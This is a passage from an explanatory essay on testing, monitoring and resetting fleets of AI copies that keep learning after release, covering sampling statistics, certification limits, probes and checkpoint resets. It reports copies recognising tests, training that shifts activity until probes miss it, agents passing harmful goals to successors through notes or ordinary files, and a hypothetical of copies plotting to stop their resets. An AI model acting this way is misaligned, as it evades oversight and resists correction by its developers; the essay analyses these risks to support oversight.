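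Real jobs will differ in size and risk. Suppose 900 copies do office work and 100 look for security holes, and the developer tests 20 of each because the security work is riskier. All the office copies pass, and four security copies fail. The 10% failure rate among the 40 tested copies is a poor estimate for the whole fleet because security copies make up half the sample but only a tenth of the fleet. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated failure rate of 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2%.

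Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards uses the same kind of weighted average for suppliers that own several types of meter, according to its *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook* (2024). A supplier may aim to keep at least 95% of its meters within the limits overall, but it must remove any type whose estimated failure rate reaches about 10%, however good the average is. Under a rule like that, the developer would have to withdraw all 100 security copies even though an estimated 98% of its fleet is fine.

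Assuring each job separately takes many more tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of all 1,000 copies are bad, the developer must test 29 copies and find none bad. To show the same for each job of 50 copies, it must test 22 from every job, or 440 in total, and again find none bad. The Office for Product Safety and Standards does not consider sampling economical for fewer than 1,201 meters of one type, a minimum that the whole fleet of 1,000 copies would not meet.

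Dividing copies by job may not be enough either. Two copies in the same billing office could diverge because one dealt with a single unusual customer, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did. The developer could group copies by how long they have worked or what feedback they have received, but each further division makes the groups smaller and requires more tests.

### What a clean sample supports

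Suppose the developer tests 258 of the thousand copies, drawn at random, and all of them pass. If ten or more of the thousand were bad, a perfect test would give this result less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the copies were bad on the day of the test. If the test has only a 50% chance of catching each bad copy, independently of the others, the developer can say only that fewer than 22 were bad. At the 35.5% detection rate from *AuditBench*, that limit rises to about 32.

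The statement covers only faults that the test can detect, in situations the test can reach. It also holds only for the test date, because the copies keep changing once they go back to work.

A clean sample also does not show that any particular one of the 742 untested copies is safe. If the developer knew that exactly ten copies were bad, 258 clean tests would raise the chance that each remaining copy was bad from 1% to 1.3%. British suppliers remain legally responsible for the accuracy of each meter even when its type passes. ISED likewise warns owners that relying on its sampling plans alone will not assure them of meeting their legal obligations on accuracy. A hospital that wants to know whether its billing copy is safe needs a test of that copy.

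### When one bad copy is too many

The share of bad utility meters is a sensible measure of safety, because a meter that reads 4% too high overcharges one household by a modest amount, which the supplier can refund. A developer could reasonably use the same measure for copies that write poor summaries or refuse too many harmless requests, because the total harm from these faults is roughly proportional to the number of bad copies.

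Canada's meter-testing rules are stricter about large errors than small ones. In one plan for lots of 501 to 1,200 meters, inspectors test 65 and accept the lot if at most one has an error above 2% and none has an error above 2.9%. A developer could similarly accept a few over-cautious copies in its sample but none that reveals a client's password. Even if the sample passes, the rest of the fleet could still include copies that would reveal one. If ten copies in a thousand would reveal a password, a sample of 65 would miss all ten about half the time.

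British inspectors record the size of each meter's error, which tells them more than a pass or fail. They accept a type of meter only if

(U − x̄) / s ≥ k

and the corresponding condition holds for the lower limit. U is the largest permitted error, x̄ the average error in the sample and s the standard deviation, which measures the spread. For a sample of 50, k is normally 1.61. A developer could treat each copy's attack success rate in the same way and notice a job drifting towards the limit before any copy crossed it. But inspectors may first discard an extreme reading, up to one in a sample of 50. In a gas meter, an extreme reading may just mean that one meter has broken. In a copy of an AI, it could be the very thing the developer is looking for.

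For the gravest harms, even a very small share of bad copies is too large. Suppose the developer has shown that at most nine copies are bad, and each bad copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of doing something disastrous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The chance of at least one disaster within a year is up to about 10%. OIML calls the choice of limit a purely political decision about how much to protect consumers, and notes that a very strict limit would mean testing nearly every meter. The first row of the table of AI copies shows why, since finding a single bad copy takes 950 tests. For harms like these, the developer would do better to restrict what every copy can do, including those that pass a test.

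### The cost of testing every copy

A computer can test every copy of an AI automatically, whereas someone has to remove a gas meter from a wall to test it. This somewhat weakens the case for sampling when there are a thousand copies. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one agent through eight standard sets of tasks costs a median of about $800 in fees. At that price, testing all thousand copies would cost $800,000 a round, compared with about $206,000 for a sample of 258. But if each copy does skilled work all day, $800 per copy every few months is a small overhead.

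But $800 pays for only one run of the ability tests, and an agent's results vary between runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a case in which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running every test eight times would raise the cost to $6.4 million a round.

Safety audits take time and money. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an automated audit whose full version puts a model through more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each and typically takes a few hours. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the model conducting the audit usually processes more text than the model being tested, so an audit may be expensive even if the copy is cheap to run.

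Rare faults take even more trials to detect, such as the 600 for a leak that occurs in one situation out of 200. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists an average cost of $6.24 per task for that model on the firm's own benchmark, or $1.42 at the model's lowest setting. If safety trials cost the same, 600 would cost about $850 to $3,700 per copy.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan argues that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. In one hypothetical scenario from the paper, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. Testing all 720,000 new versions a day at $800 each would cost $576 million a day. Testing each model once a day would cost each company about $292,000 a year, which it could afford, but the model would change 1,440 times between tests.

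In Chan's other scenario, half of all adults, or roughly three billion people, each have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. The cheapest set of tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) averages $13 per evaluation, so testing every assistant once would cost $39 billion even at that price. If about 300 randomly chosen assistants were tested and all passed, that would be enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the assistants were bad. But while 1% of a thousand copies is only 10, 1% of three billion is 30 million, which could still mean harm on an enormous scale.

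Falling model prices will reduce the cost of testing less than one might expect. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running one widely used coding benchmark stayed roughly constant while the price of using models fell. Researchers have also shortened tests. Hugging Face reports that this has cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200, but for tests of agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These methods aim to preserve the ranking of models. The method for agents keeps tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70%, so it would discard a safety test that nearly every copy passes, even if no other test exposed the rare bad copy.

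Developers can cover every copy with less work by running a small check on each update. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) proposes comparing a model's responses before and after each update in a stored set of situations, which the developer hides from the part of the system that generates updates. Hiding them makes it harder for copies to learn to pass the tests. The amount of testing grows with the number of stored situations, and the guarantee does not cover what happens when the model uses untested tools.

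Chan suggests using probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for warning signs. They need a fraction of the computation it takes for another model to read its output. She doubts they would be enough alone, but they could help a developer decide which copies to test fully. In *A Contemplation on Electricity Meters In-Service Surveillance Assisted by Remote Error Monitoring*, Nakutis and Kaškonas (2020) propose something similar for electricity meters, using remote readings to spot failing batches early.

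A developer with money for 258 full tests could spend 150 on the copies that its probes rank as most suspicious and draw the other 108 at random from the whole fleet. The random tests are necessary because a probe may miss a new kind of fault. If the full test caught every bad copy and all 108 random copies passed, the results would support an upper limit of about 2.6% on the share of bad copies in the fleet, whether or not the probes worked.

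## Testing where learning can lead before release

Sampling finds bad copies only after deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to find out before release what the copies could become. A mathematical result limits how much their method, or any other test of behaviour, can establish.

### Two policies with the same test results

The result comes from *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, 2026), which treats an AI as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. For a copy that keeps learning, the history includes everything it has seen and done since release, because any of it may have shaped the copy's notes or weights. An auditor reads test transcripts and must decide whether the risk in use is below some limit.

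Suppose the longest test lasts a week, while the law firm's copy will work for six months. Let B be the set of histories in which the copy has worked for at least three months and then finds a partner's password in a file. No test reaches B. Take a policy π₁ that behaves well everywhere, so that in B it reports the password, and define a second policy π₂ for each history h:

π₂(h) = π₁(h) if h is not in B

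π₂(h) = use the password if h is in B

At every step of a test, each action is as likely under one policy as under the other, so each possible transcript is too. Any rule the auditor uses to reach a verdict will therefore pass both policies equally often. If it passes the safe policy 95% of the time, it also passes the unsafe one 95% of the time. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't change this. If 5% of the copies in use reach B, 5% of the copies running π₂ will misuse a password, and an auditor who certified a rate below 1% was wrong.

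Evaluators can't test every possible history of a frozen model either, but the problem is smaller. Each session starts from the same state, so a history is no longer than a session, and evaluators can reproduce any session they think of. When learning persists across sessions, histories can last months instead of hours, and there are far more of them that evaluators can't test.

Liu's proof requires only that nothing rules π₂ out, and does not show that training tends to produce anything like it. The agents Zhao and colleagues studied became less safe on ordinary test prompts, where anyone could measure the decline. Someone who thinks networks behave alike in similar situations can reasonably consider π₂ unlikely, but then the certificate depends on that belief as well as on the tests.

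*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related limit for an evaluator who may try any input and choose each one after seeing earlier answers. To be right about every possible policy, the evaluator must try at least kᴸ + L − 1 inputs, where k is the number of possible symbols and L is the length of the context. With ten symbols and a context of only 20 symbols, that is more than 10²⁰ inputs.

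### When the dangerous situation is only rare

Suppose the tests can reach B but seldom do. If each test episode reaches it with probability ε, the chance that m independent episodes all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives

m ≈ ln(20)/ε ≈ 3/ε

An evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of reaching a situation that comes up once in 10,000 episodes. The number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the situation comes up in an episode, and Liu proves that no method based only on behaviour can avoid this growth.

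A thousand copies that each run 1,000 episodes will run a million in total. If the situation comes up at the same rate in use as in the tests, the copies will meet it about 100 times.

After release, an AI may also encounter a situation far more often than it did in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested with almost no snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. If one test drive in 10,000 has snow, 1,000 test drives have a 90% chance of including none. If one car always copes with snow and another always fails in it, then by Srivastava's theorem, any method of estimating the failure rate on snowy roads from those 1,000 drives will be off by an average of at least 23 percentage points for one of the two cars.

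An evaluator can afford to run 30,000 short tasks, which would cost between $43,000 and $187,000 at the $1.42 to $6.24 per task that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6 Astra. Testing is much harder when the danger takes a whole career to develop. If one six-month career in 1,000 makes a copy dangerous, an evaluator needs to simulate about 3,000 careers for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. That is three times as much work as the whole fleet of a thousand copies does in its first six months, and in that time the fleet has a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous copy.

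### Assumptions that would restore a certificate

Test results can support a certificate if something links the histories in the tests to those in use. Liu calls such a link a bridge assumption. He names three kinds and allows for others, such as the last one in this table.

| Bridge | Example for the law firm's copy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that reach more histories | Evaluators give the copy three months of simulated work, then leave a password in a file | Simulated months differ from real ones |
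| Limits built into the system | The copy's memory holds only the past week, so no history in use is longer than a test | The copy leaves itself reminders in the firm's own files |
| Trusted evidence other than behaviour | A check of the copy's internal activity finds its refusal mechanism intact | Learning changes the network so that the check misreads it |
| A known link between rates | No situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests | The firm takes on a new kind of client |

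Reaching more histories can greatly reduce the testing needed. If evaluators leave a password in one file out of ten, about 30 episodes can test what would otherwise take 30,000. But evaluators can do this only for dangers they have thought of. Srivastava proves that if the dangerous inputs follow no pattern the evaluator can guess, choosing tests cleverly does not help in the worst case.

Because the failure rates in tests and in use are linked, a test result can put an upper limit on the failure rate in use. If 30,000 test episodes produce no failure, the failure rate in tests is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in tests, the failure rate in use is below one in 1,000, with the same confidence.

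A safety certificate has to list the assumptions it relies on, because each one needs its own support. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a bound on reliability, the assumptions behind that bound, and a scope that names the model versions and the mix of tasks. The certificate does not apply outside that scope.

### Simulated careers

Pacchiardi and colleagues want to reach more histories by testing copies as they learn. Their proposal works like this:

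1. Evaluators start many copies from the release checkpoint and put each through a long run of simulated work, spread over many sessions.
2. Some of the work follows scripts, including attacks. Some comes from simulated users who react to what the copy does. In some runs the copy chooses its own next task.
3. The copy receives feedback from fixed rules, from simulated people or from its own reflection, and learns from it just as it would in use.
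4. At regular intervals the evaluators switch learning off, measure the copy's abilities and tendencies, and switch learning on again.
5. They use the records to train a monitor, a program that takes a copy's present state and its next tasks and predicts what later measurements will show.
6. After release, the monitor forecasts where each real copy is heading. It also warns when a copy is becoming hard to predict or when someone seems to be manipulating it.

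Before release, developers can let test copies of an AI learn through simulated use and measure how they change, much as aircraft makers put a test airframe through tens of thousands of simulated flights to find out where it will crack. Switching learning off during each measurement keeps the copies from learning the tests.

In an example with invented numbers, evaluators run 200 simulated careers of 26 weeks each and test each copy weekly. The 5,200 rounds of tests, at $800 each, cost about $4.2 million, plus the cost of the simulated work. At the same price per round, testing a thousand real copies every day for six months would cost $144 million.

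Suppose 12 of the 200 copies end up refusing too few harmful requests. The evaluators can then estimate that about 6% of careers end badly. Suppose nine of those 12 had already begun to refuse less in their first month, as had ten of the 188 that ended well. When a real copy shows the same early fall, the monitor can give it a 9 in 19 chance, or 47%, of ending badly. The developer can test such forecasts by checking whether about 47% of the copies that receive this one go bad.

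Nobody has built a test of where learning can lead over a long deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one session, and a few narrow tests of systems with memory. Robotics has a similar gap. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) found no benchmark designed for humanoid robots that improve themselves in use. They suggest measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, the downsides of each change while it is under way, and how often a change makes the robot less safe.

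The copies also have to mistake the simulation for real deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a copy might explore differently once it realises that evaluators are watching.

### Small differences and several end states

Even with a perfect simulation, the evaluators could face two obstacles that Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow from the mathematics of changing systems.

Forecasts of how copies will change can fail because small differences between them can grow. Suppose two copies have refusal rates only 0.1 percentage points apart, and their work makes the gap double every week. After nine weeks the gap is 51 points. A monitor that measures refusal to the nearest 0.1 points can't distinguish the copies at the start, so its forecast will be the same for both and badly wrong for at least one. Measuring ten times more finely takes about 100 times as many test prompts and extends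 the forecast by just over three weeks.

This is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, even though meteorologists know the equations. But climate is much more predictable than weather, and copies could likewise be more predictable as a group than individually. Evaluators might learn from simulated careers that about 6% of copies go bad without learning which ones. That would help a developer decide whether to release the copies at all, but not which ones to watch.

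The other obstacle is that learning may have several stable end states. Suppose that each week, feedback moves a copy that carries out fewer than half of the risky requests it receives halfway towards carrying out 10%. A copy that carries out more than half moves halfway towards 90%, because its users have come to expect it to comply. The developer releases every copy at 30%. Ordinary copies fall to 20%, then 15%, then 12.5%, and every simulated career ends near 10%.

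Then one demanding client pushes a real copy up to 55%. The next week it is at 72.5%, then 81%, and it settles near 90%, where it stays after the client has gone. If one career in 1,000 includes such a client, there is an 82% chance that 200 simulated careers will include none. In that case, the evaluators would report that the system always settles down safely.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that both obstacles are plausible in AI that keeps learning, but they present no measurements. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent stayed steady for 60 rounds and then collapsed. This looks like a case of the second obstacle, though one small experiment is weak evidence. An attacker could make either problem worse by searching for inputs that trigger a failure.

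Evaluators can therefore conclude more from a bad outcome in a simulated career than from a good one. If one copy learns from simulated billing work to conceal errors, they know that this learning procedure can produce such a copy, though they still have to ask whether real users would supply the same experience. If 200 copies all turn out well, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of careers like the simulated ones end badly. They can't say that none do, and the bound doesn't cover other kinds of career, including those nobody has thought to simulate.

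### Learning that evaluators can predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that developers can choose how their systems learn, and should prefer methods that avoid the two obstacles. Their most promising suggestion is a contractive update, which brings copies closer together whenever they have the same experience. If two copies differ by some gap before an update, then

gap after ≤ c × gap before + d

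where c is less than 1 and d is the most that a difference in one week's experience can add. Copies that start out identical can never be further apart than d + cd + c²d + …, which adds up to d/(1 − c). If c is 0.8 and a week's experience can change the refusal rate by at most 2 points, no two copies will ever differ by more than 10 points. That includes the gap between a real copy and a simulated one that evaluators have tested. Small differences shrink instead of growing, and copies with the same experience can't settle in different end states.

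Contraction would be an excellent bridge assumption if a developer could prove it about a real system, but it also gradually erases what a copy learns. With c at 0.8, only 11% of the effect of a week's experience remains ten weeks later. Nobody who kept so little could become an expert lawyer or accumulate the twenty years of understanding that Byrnes describes. A developer would want contraction for the tendencies that matter to safety but not for legal knowledge, which again requires separating the two inside a network.

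Gated learning gives up less. A gate stops a copy from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. In the doubling example, a developer who can tolerate a gap of 10 points would have to stop each copy's learning after six weeks, when the gap has reached 6.4, and re-assess the copy before letting it continue. Nguyen and colleagues describe a stricter gate for robots, which checks every update. The robot's software stays fixed while it acts. On a cycle of hours to months, the robot proposes a change to itself, and a learned model of the world predicts the results before the robot adopts the change. Their survey found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent a series of updates from eroding abilities that safety depends on. A gate also depends on the accuracy of its check, and in the trading experiments of Lin and colleagues, the check agreed with later results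 little more than half the time.

The last of these devices is an automatic pause, which stops learning when the monitor's forecasts become uncertain or a copy goes beyond what the simulated careers covered. This should work well against growing sensitivity, because the monitor can detect that its own errors are growing. It would work less well against a hidden end state. For the customer-service agent, the monitor's forecasts would have been confident and reassuring for the first 60 rounds.

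The goal a copy pursues as it learns also matters. A copy built to seek out novelty is harder to forecast, but its simulated careers explore more of the possible end states. One built to avoid surprises is steadier but may get stuck in a bad state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that no general-purpose learner may be able to avoid both obstacles, and say that only experiments on today's systems can settle the question. They also concede that adopting these designs would be voluntary and that some developers won't do it.

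### Months of connected memories

A simulated career has to give a copy a believable past. Evaluators can fill a memory with six months of invented notes in an afternoon, but Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that they may be unable to reproduce the long chain of causes behind a real memory, or the selection that determined which notes survived.

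Suppose the law firm's copy notes in January that one partner dislikes long caveats. In March it shortens a warning, the partner praises the result, and the copy keeps a note about what worked. By May it has dropped three older notes that recommended caution, because it never used them. Each remaining note is true and harmless on its own, but months of pressure to please one person shaped which notes remain. That pressure is missing when an evaluator invents notes one by one.

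Simulating a copy's full career would supply some evidence of where its learning can lead, if the simulated partner is as consistent and as odd as a real one. A developer could also release 20 copies six months before the rest and let evaluators test duplicates that include the copies' memories. Those histories would be real, but they would come from only 20 jobs, and the developer would have to wait six months to release the rest.

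How much this matters depends on how strongly deployment selects for bad tendencies. One commenter on the essay argues that selection among written memories during deployment is probably gentler than reinforcement learning, so a model that finished training without a desire for power is very unlikely to develop one later. The commenter admits that this argument is weaker if the developer trained hard against such tendencies and then stopped. Another commenter points out that, unlike training, deployment happens many times in parallel. Copies that specialise for weeks or months will vary more, which raises the chance that at least one goes wrong. The two views are compatible, since a small risk for each copy can add up to a large risk across many copies.

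### Checks on internal mechanisms

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a check that doesn't depend on simulating anyone's past. It compares behavioural tests to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards. Instead of repeating the drive, an inspector could check that the brakes are still connected to the wheels. For an AI, the inspector would check that the internal mechanisms that produce refusals are still intact after the latest learning.

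Evaluators have other reasons to examine a model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for access to them because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) cites an experiment in which a reasoning model's internal signal to refuse dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, before it gave any answer.

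Since the Initiative made its suggestion in January 2026, several researchers have tested the simplest tool for such checks, a linear probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's internal activity and raises an alarm if the sum is high. The researchers train a probe on one version of a model and apply it, unchanged, to a later version.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, did this with two models and 12 kinds of update. He scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compressing a model's weights to save memory hardly affected the probes. After further training, 43% to 54% of them lost at least 0.05, and about 14% fell below 0.7, which Duan counts as unusable. The results depended heavily on what the probe was looking for:

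| What the probe detects | Large drop, all updates | Unusable, all updates |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The information was usually still in the network, but in a slightly different place. New probes trained on the updated models recovered about 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also found a repair that needed no labelled examples. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, worked out how the internal activity had shifted, and corrected for the shift before applying the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

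Longer training can damage probes more. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes did little better than guessing within 1,500 further training steps. A similar correction restored them in all nine cases. So a copy that learned every day would need its probes corrected regularly, and its developer would have to store the original checkpoint's responses for comparison.

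More recent evidence looks better for probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each. One successor had learned from 800,000 examples of another model's output, a large change. The internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' scores on the main test set changed by at most 0.03.

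Tsatsos and Duan disagree less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words, and Duan used the same set for the probe that held up best. Tsatsos also picked the layer of the network where the probe worked best, while Duan counted six fixed layers, whether or not the probe worked well there. A developer who chooses the prompts and layer carefully could probably keep a refusal probe working through a good deal of learning. A privacy probe, which the law firm and the hospital would both want, looks much less dependable.

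A probe that survives may still detect the wrong thing. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful, so they partly detect alarming language. They might miss a copy that had learned to do harm in polite, routine office prose.

Developers can also train a model to keep chosen information easy to extract. Dingeto did this by adding small predictors during training that rewarded the model for it. Newly trained probes then scored 0.95 or more in most settings, compared with about 0.8 without this training, though the model became slightly worse at predicting text. It is not yet known whether the effect would last through months of learning on the job.

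*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that when training penalises whatever a fixed probe detects, the model's internal activity shifts until the probe no longer detects it. The same danger might develop slowly if a developer retires every copy with a bad probe reading and starts new copies from the rest.

The Initiative also hoped that internal checks would reveal damage before behaviour changed, but *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that behaviour changed first. When researchers trained a model on an artificial language with some of its rules removed, the model soon stopped using those rules, while its internal representation of them changed slowly. If the same happens with safety, a copy could stop refusing while the probe still found everything that refusal needs.

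## Returning copies to an audited checkpoint

A developer that can't predict how its copies will change as they learn can still limit how long each copy keeps what it learns. It evaluates one checkpoint thoroughly and lets the copies work for, say, a month. It then rolls them back, replacing every changed copy with a fresh one from the same checkpoint, so nobody has to work out which copies have gone wrong.

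### Shulman's proposal and Hanson's reply

The idea is older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied it to emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties. The owner could learn what these are by giving copies exhaustive psychological tests, placing them in staged situations and inspecting the software directly. To keep experience from changing the copies' values, the owner would let each one work only briefly before replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state.

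For a task of less than an hour, the owner could start a copy from the emulation's most productive moment and delete it afterwards. If a longer job required learning, the owner would save a new snapshot once the emulation had learned enough and copy that. Shulman does not discuss retesting the emulation's loyalties at that point, although the learning could have changed them.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an October 2011 blog post, that copies that work only briefly could produce much less innovation. Copies adapt to their tasks, and their adaptations may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than that task's specialist. Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it. If its parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and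 removing those changes could require a lot of resources.

A full reset restores a copy's values along with everything else, so the owner doesn't have to separate its values from its knowledge. That separation becomes necessary when the owner wants to keep some of what a copy learned, such as the law firm copy's legal knowledge, without the bad habits that came with it.

An online discussion in June 2011 considered an extreme version, in which an emulated scientist returns to the original state after every hour of experience and can leave only a book for the next copy. One participant pointed out that each copy would need time to absorb what earlier ones had learned. If every copy adds a page that takes a minute to read, the sixty-first copy spends its whole hour reading. Another participant worried that the copies might come to dislike the resets and use the book to pass on a plan for stopping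 them.

Participants also disagreed about whether resetting a mind wrongs it. One called it mass murder, while others said they would volunteer. Shulman thinks some emulations would consent, because many people who have considered the question agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity. On this view, replacing an emulation with last night's copy may be no worse than forgetting an evening out. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent such uses of emulations. The saved version's consent may not be enough, since a copy could change its mind while it works.

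### How often to reset

Suppose each good copy goes bad at a constant rate λ of 1% a month, and stays bad until the developer replaces it. The chance that a copy is bad t months after its last reset is 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer resets each copy every T months, averaging this chance over the interval gives the share of copies that are bad at a typical moment:

average share bad = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) ≈ λT / 2

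At a typical moment, about 5 of 1,000 copies are bad with monthly resets, and about 29 are bad with resets every six months. Without resets, 58 would be bad after six months and 113 after a year. The approximation works when λT is small, and it implies that halving the reset interval roughly halves the number of bad copies.

The developer could instead re-assess every copy at the same intervals, replace those that fail and let the others continue. If each test catches a share d of the bad copies, a bad copy works for half an interval on average before its first test. It then works for another 1/d − 1 intervals, on average, before a test catches it. In the long run, the average share of bad copies is therefore about λT × (1/d − 1/2). The exact figures are:

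| Policy | Bad copies per 1,000, monthly | Bad copies per 1,000, every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Reset every copy | 5 | 29 |
| Re-assess, test catches all bad copies | 5 | 29 |
| Re-assess, test catches 90% | 6 | 36 |
| Re-assess, test catches 50% | 15 | 83 |
| Re-assess, test catches 18% | 48 | 233 |

The last row uses the detection rate from the earlier example in which most bad copies recognise the test. With a perfect test, re-assessment does as well as resets and also lets the good copies keep what they have learned. With a poor test, resets do much better.

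Monthly resets also remove any faults that the test can't detect, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose half of all faults are undetectable and a monthly test catches all the others. With testing alone, about 110 of the 1,000 copies would have an undetectable fault after two years, and the number would still be rising.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

The formula assumes that every fresh copy starts out good. If there is a 2% chance that the audit missed a serious flaw in the checkpoint, there is a 2% chance that all thousand copies are bad, however often the developer resets them. Resets could also bring back a flaw that some copies had learned to correct.

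It also assumes that copies go bad independently of their jobs. Suppose that ten of the thousand jobs turn any copy bad within two weeks, perhaps because a demanding client always rewards it for ignoring a rule. With monthly resets, the copies in those jobs are bad about half the time, for an average of 5 bad copies. With six-monthly resets the average is about 9, so resetting six times as often reduces the number of bad copies by less than half. But if fresh copies keep going bad in the same job, that shows the job is part of the cause.

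The rate at which copies go bad may not be constant either. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe early and then levelled off. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 3% chance of going bad in its first month and none after that. Without resets, 30 copies go bad. Monthly resets cut the number of bad copies at a typical moment to about 15, but they also repeat the risky first month for every job, so 360 copies go bad over a year. If each bad copy leaks one password as soon as it goes bad, monthly resets lead to 12 times as many leaks. The developer would do better to test each copy after a month and keep those that pass.

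Copies that work together can also spread faults to one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers how unsafe behaviour arises, how it spreads between agents, and how they recover from it. Suppose each bad copy turns another one bad every two months, on average, and the developer staggers the resets across the fleet. With monthly resets, a bad copy stays in use for about half a month and turns an average of 0.25 others bad, so the fault dies out. With resets every six months, it stays in use for about three months and turns 1.5 others bad, so the fault keeps spreading. In this example, the interval has to be shorter than four months to stop the spread. Resetting every copy at once would clear the fault at any interval, but all work would have to stop briefly.

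### What a reset discards

Frequent resets erase useful skills that copies have learned. Suppose a new copy at the law firm can handle 60% of its tasks without help and improves by 5 percentage points a month. It handles 62.5% on average with monthly resets and 75% with six-monthly resets. A firm that uses its copy to draft routine letters might reasonably accept 29 bad copies per 1,000 in exchange for the extra skill, but a hospital whose copy can issue refunds might not.

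A reset can also remove good judgement. A copy that handles billing might have learned that a certain caller keeps pretending to be a doctor. Its replacement would have to learn this again, possibly after giving the caller a patient's records.

The developer could store the old copy's full state instead of deleting it, which would help investigators if a problem came to light later. Stored copies are also well suited to sampling because they no longer change. The developer could test a random sample of the copies it retires each month to estimate how quickly copies become unsafe, then use that estimate to choose the interval between resets. A test that misses problems would make the estimate too low.

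### Notes that survive a reset

A natural compromise is to reset the copy but let it keep some notes. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, studied what agents should keep when they return to an earlier point in a task. An agent that keeps nothing may repeat its mistake, but if it keeps everything, some of that information may no longer be true. Their system keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of past attempts and an explanation of the latest failure, but leaves out claims about the agent's current situation. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

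Those experiments reset the environment along with the agent, but the law firm resets only the copy. The client still has the contract that the old copy sent, so the new copy needs to know about it. A reasonable rule would be to keep facts about each case, such as deadlines and documents sent, and discard advice about how to behave, such as a note that one partner dislikes long warnings.

Even a factual note can do damage if it is wrong. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents given a correct memory record, a corrupted version of it, or neither, in 150 cases where everything else stayed the same. A single corrupted record made agents fail tasks and take unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed.

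Notes can also carry a bad goal to a fresh copy, much as the participant in the 2011 discussion feared. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent instructions that made it misaligned and put it in a situation where it couldn't act on its goal. A second agent, with ordinary instructions, later worked with the notes the first had left. Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the second agent carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, and in 18% when those instructions described only what the first agent cared about.

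The researchers created the misalignment on purpose, so these figures are better evidence of what happens after misalignment arises than of how often it would arise in ordinary work. In one comparison, an AI auditor that screened the notes cut the success rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory tool cut it to 11% rather than zero, because some agents left the goal in ordinary files instead. Resetting a copy's official memory is therefore not enough if its successor can read the old copy's folders.

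If notes pass the fault to the fresh copy in a share r of cases, the reset has the same effect on the interval arithmetic as a test that misses a share r of the bad copies. If r were 34%, monthly resets would leave about 10 bad copies per 1,000 instead of 5. If r were 50%, they would leave 15.

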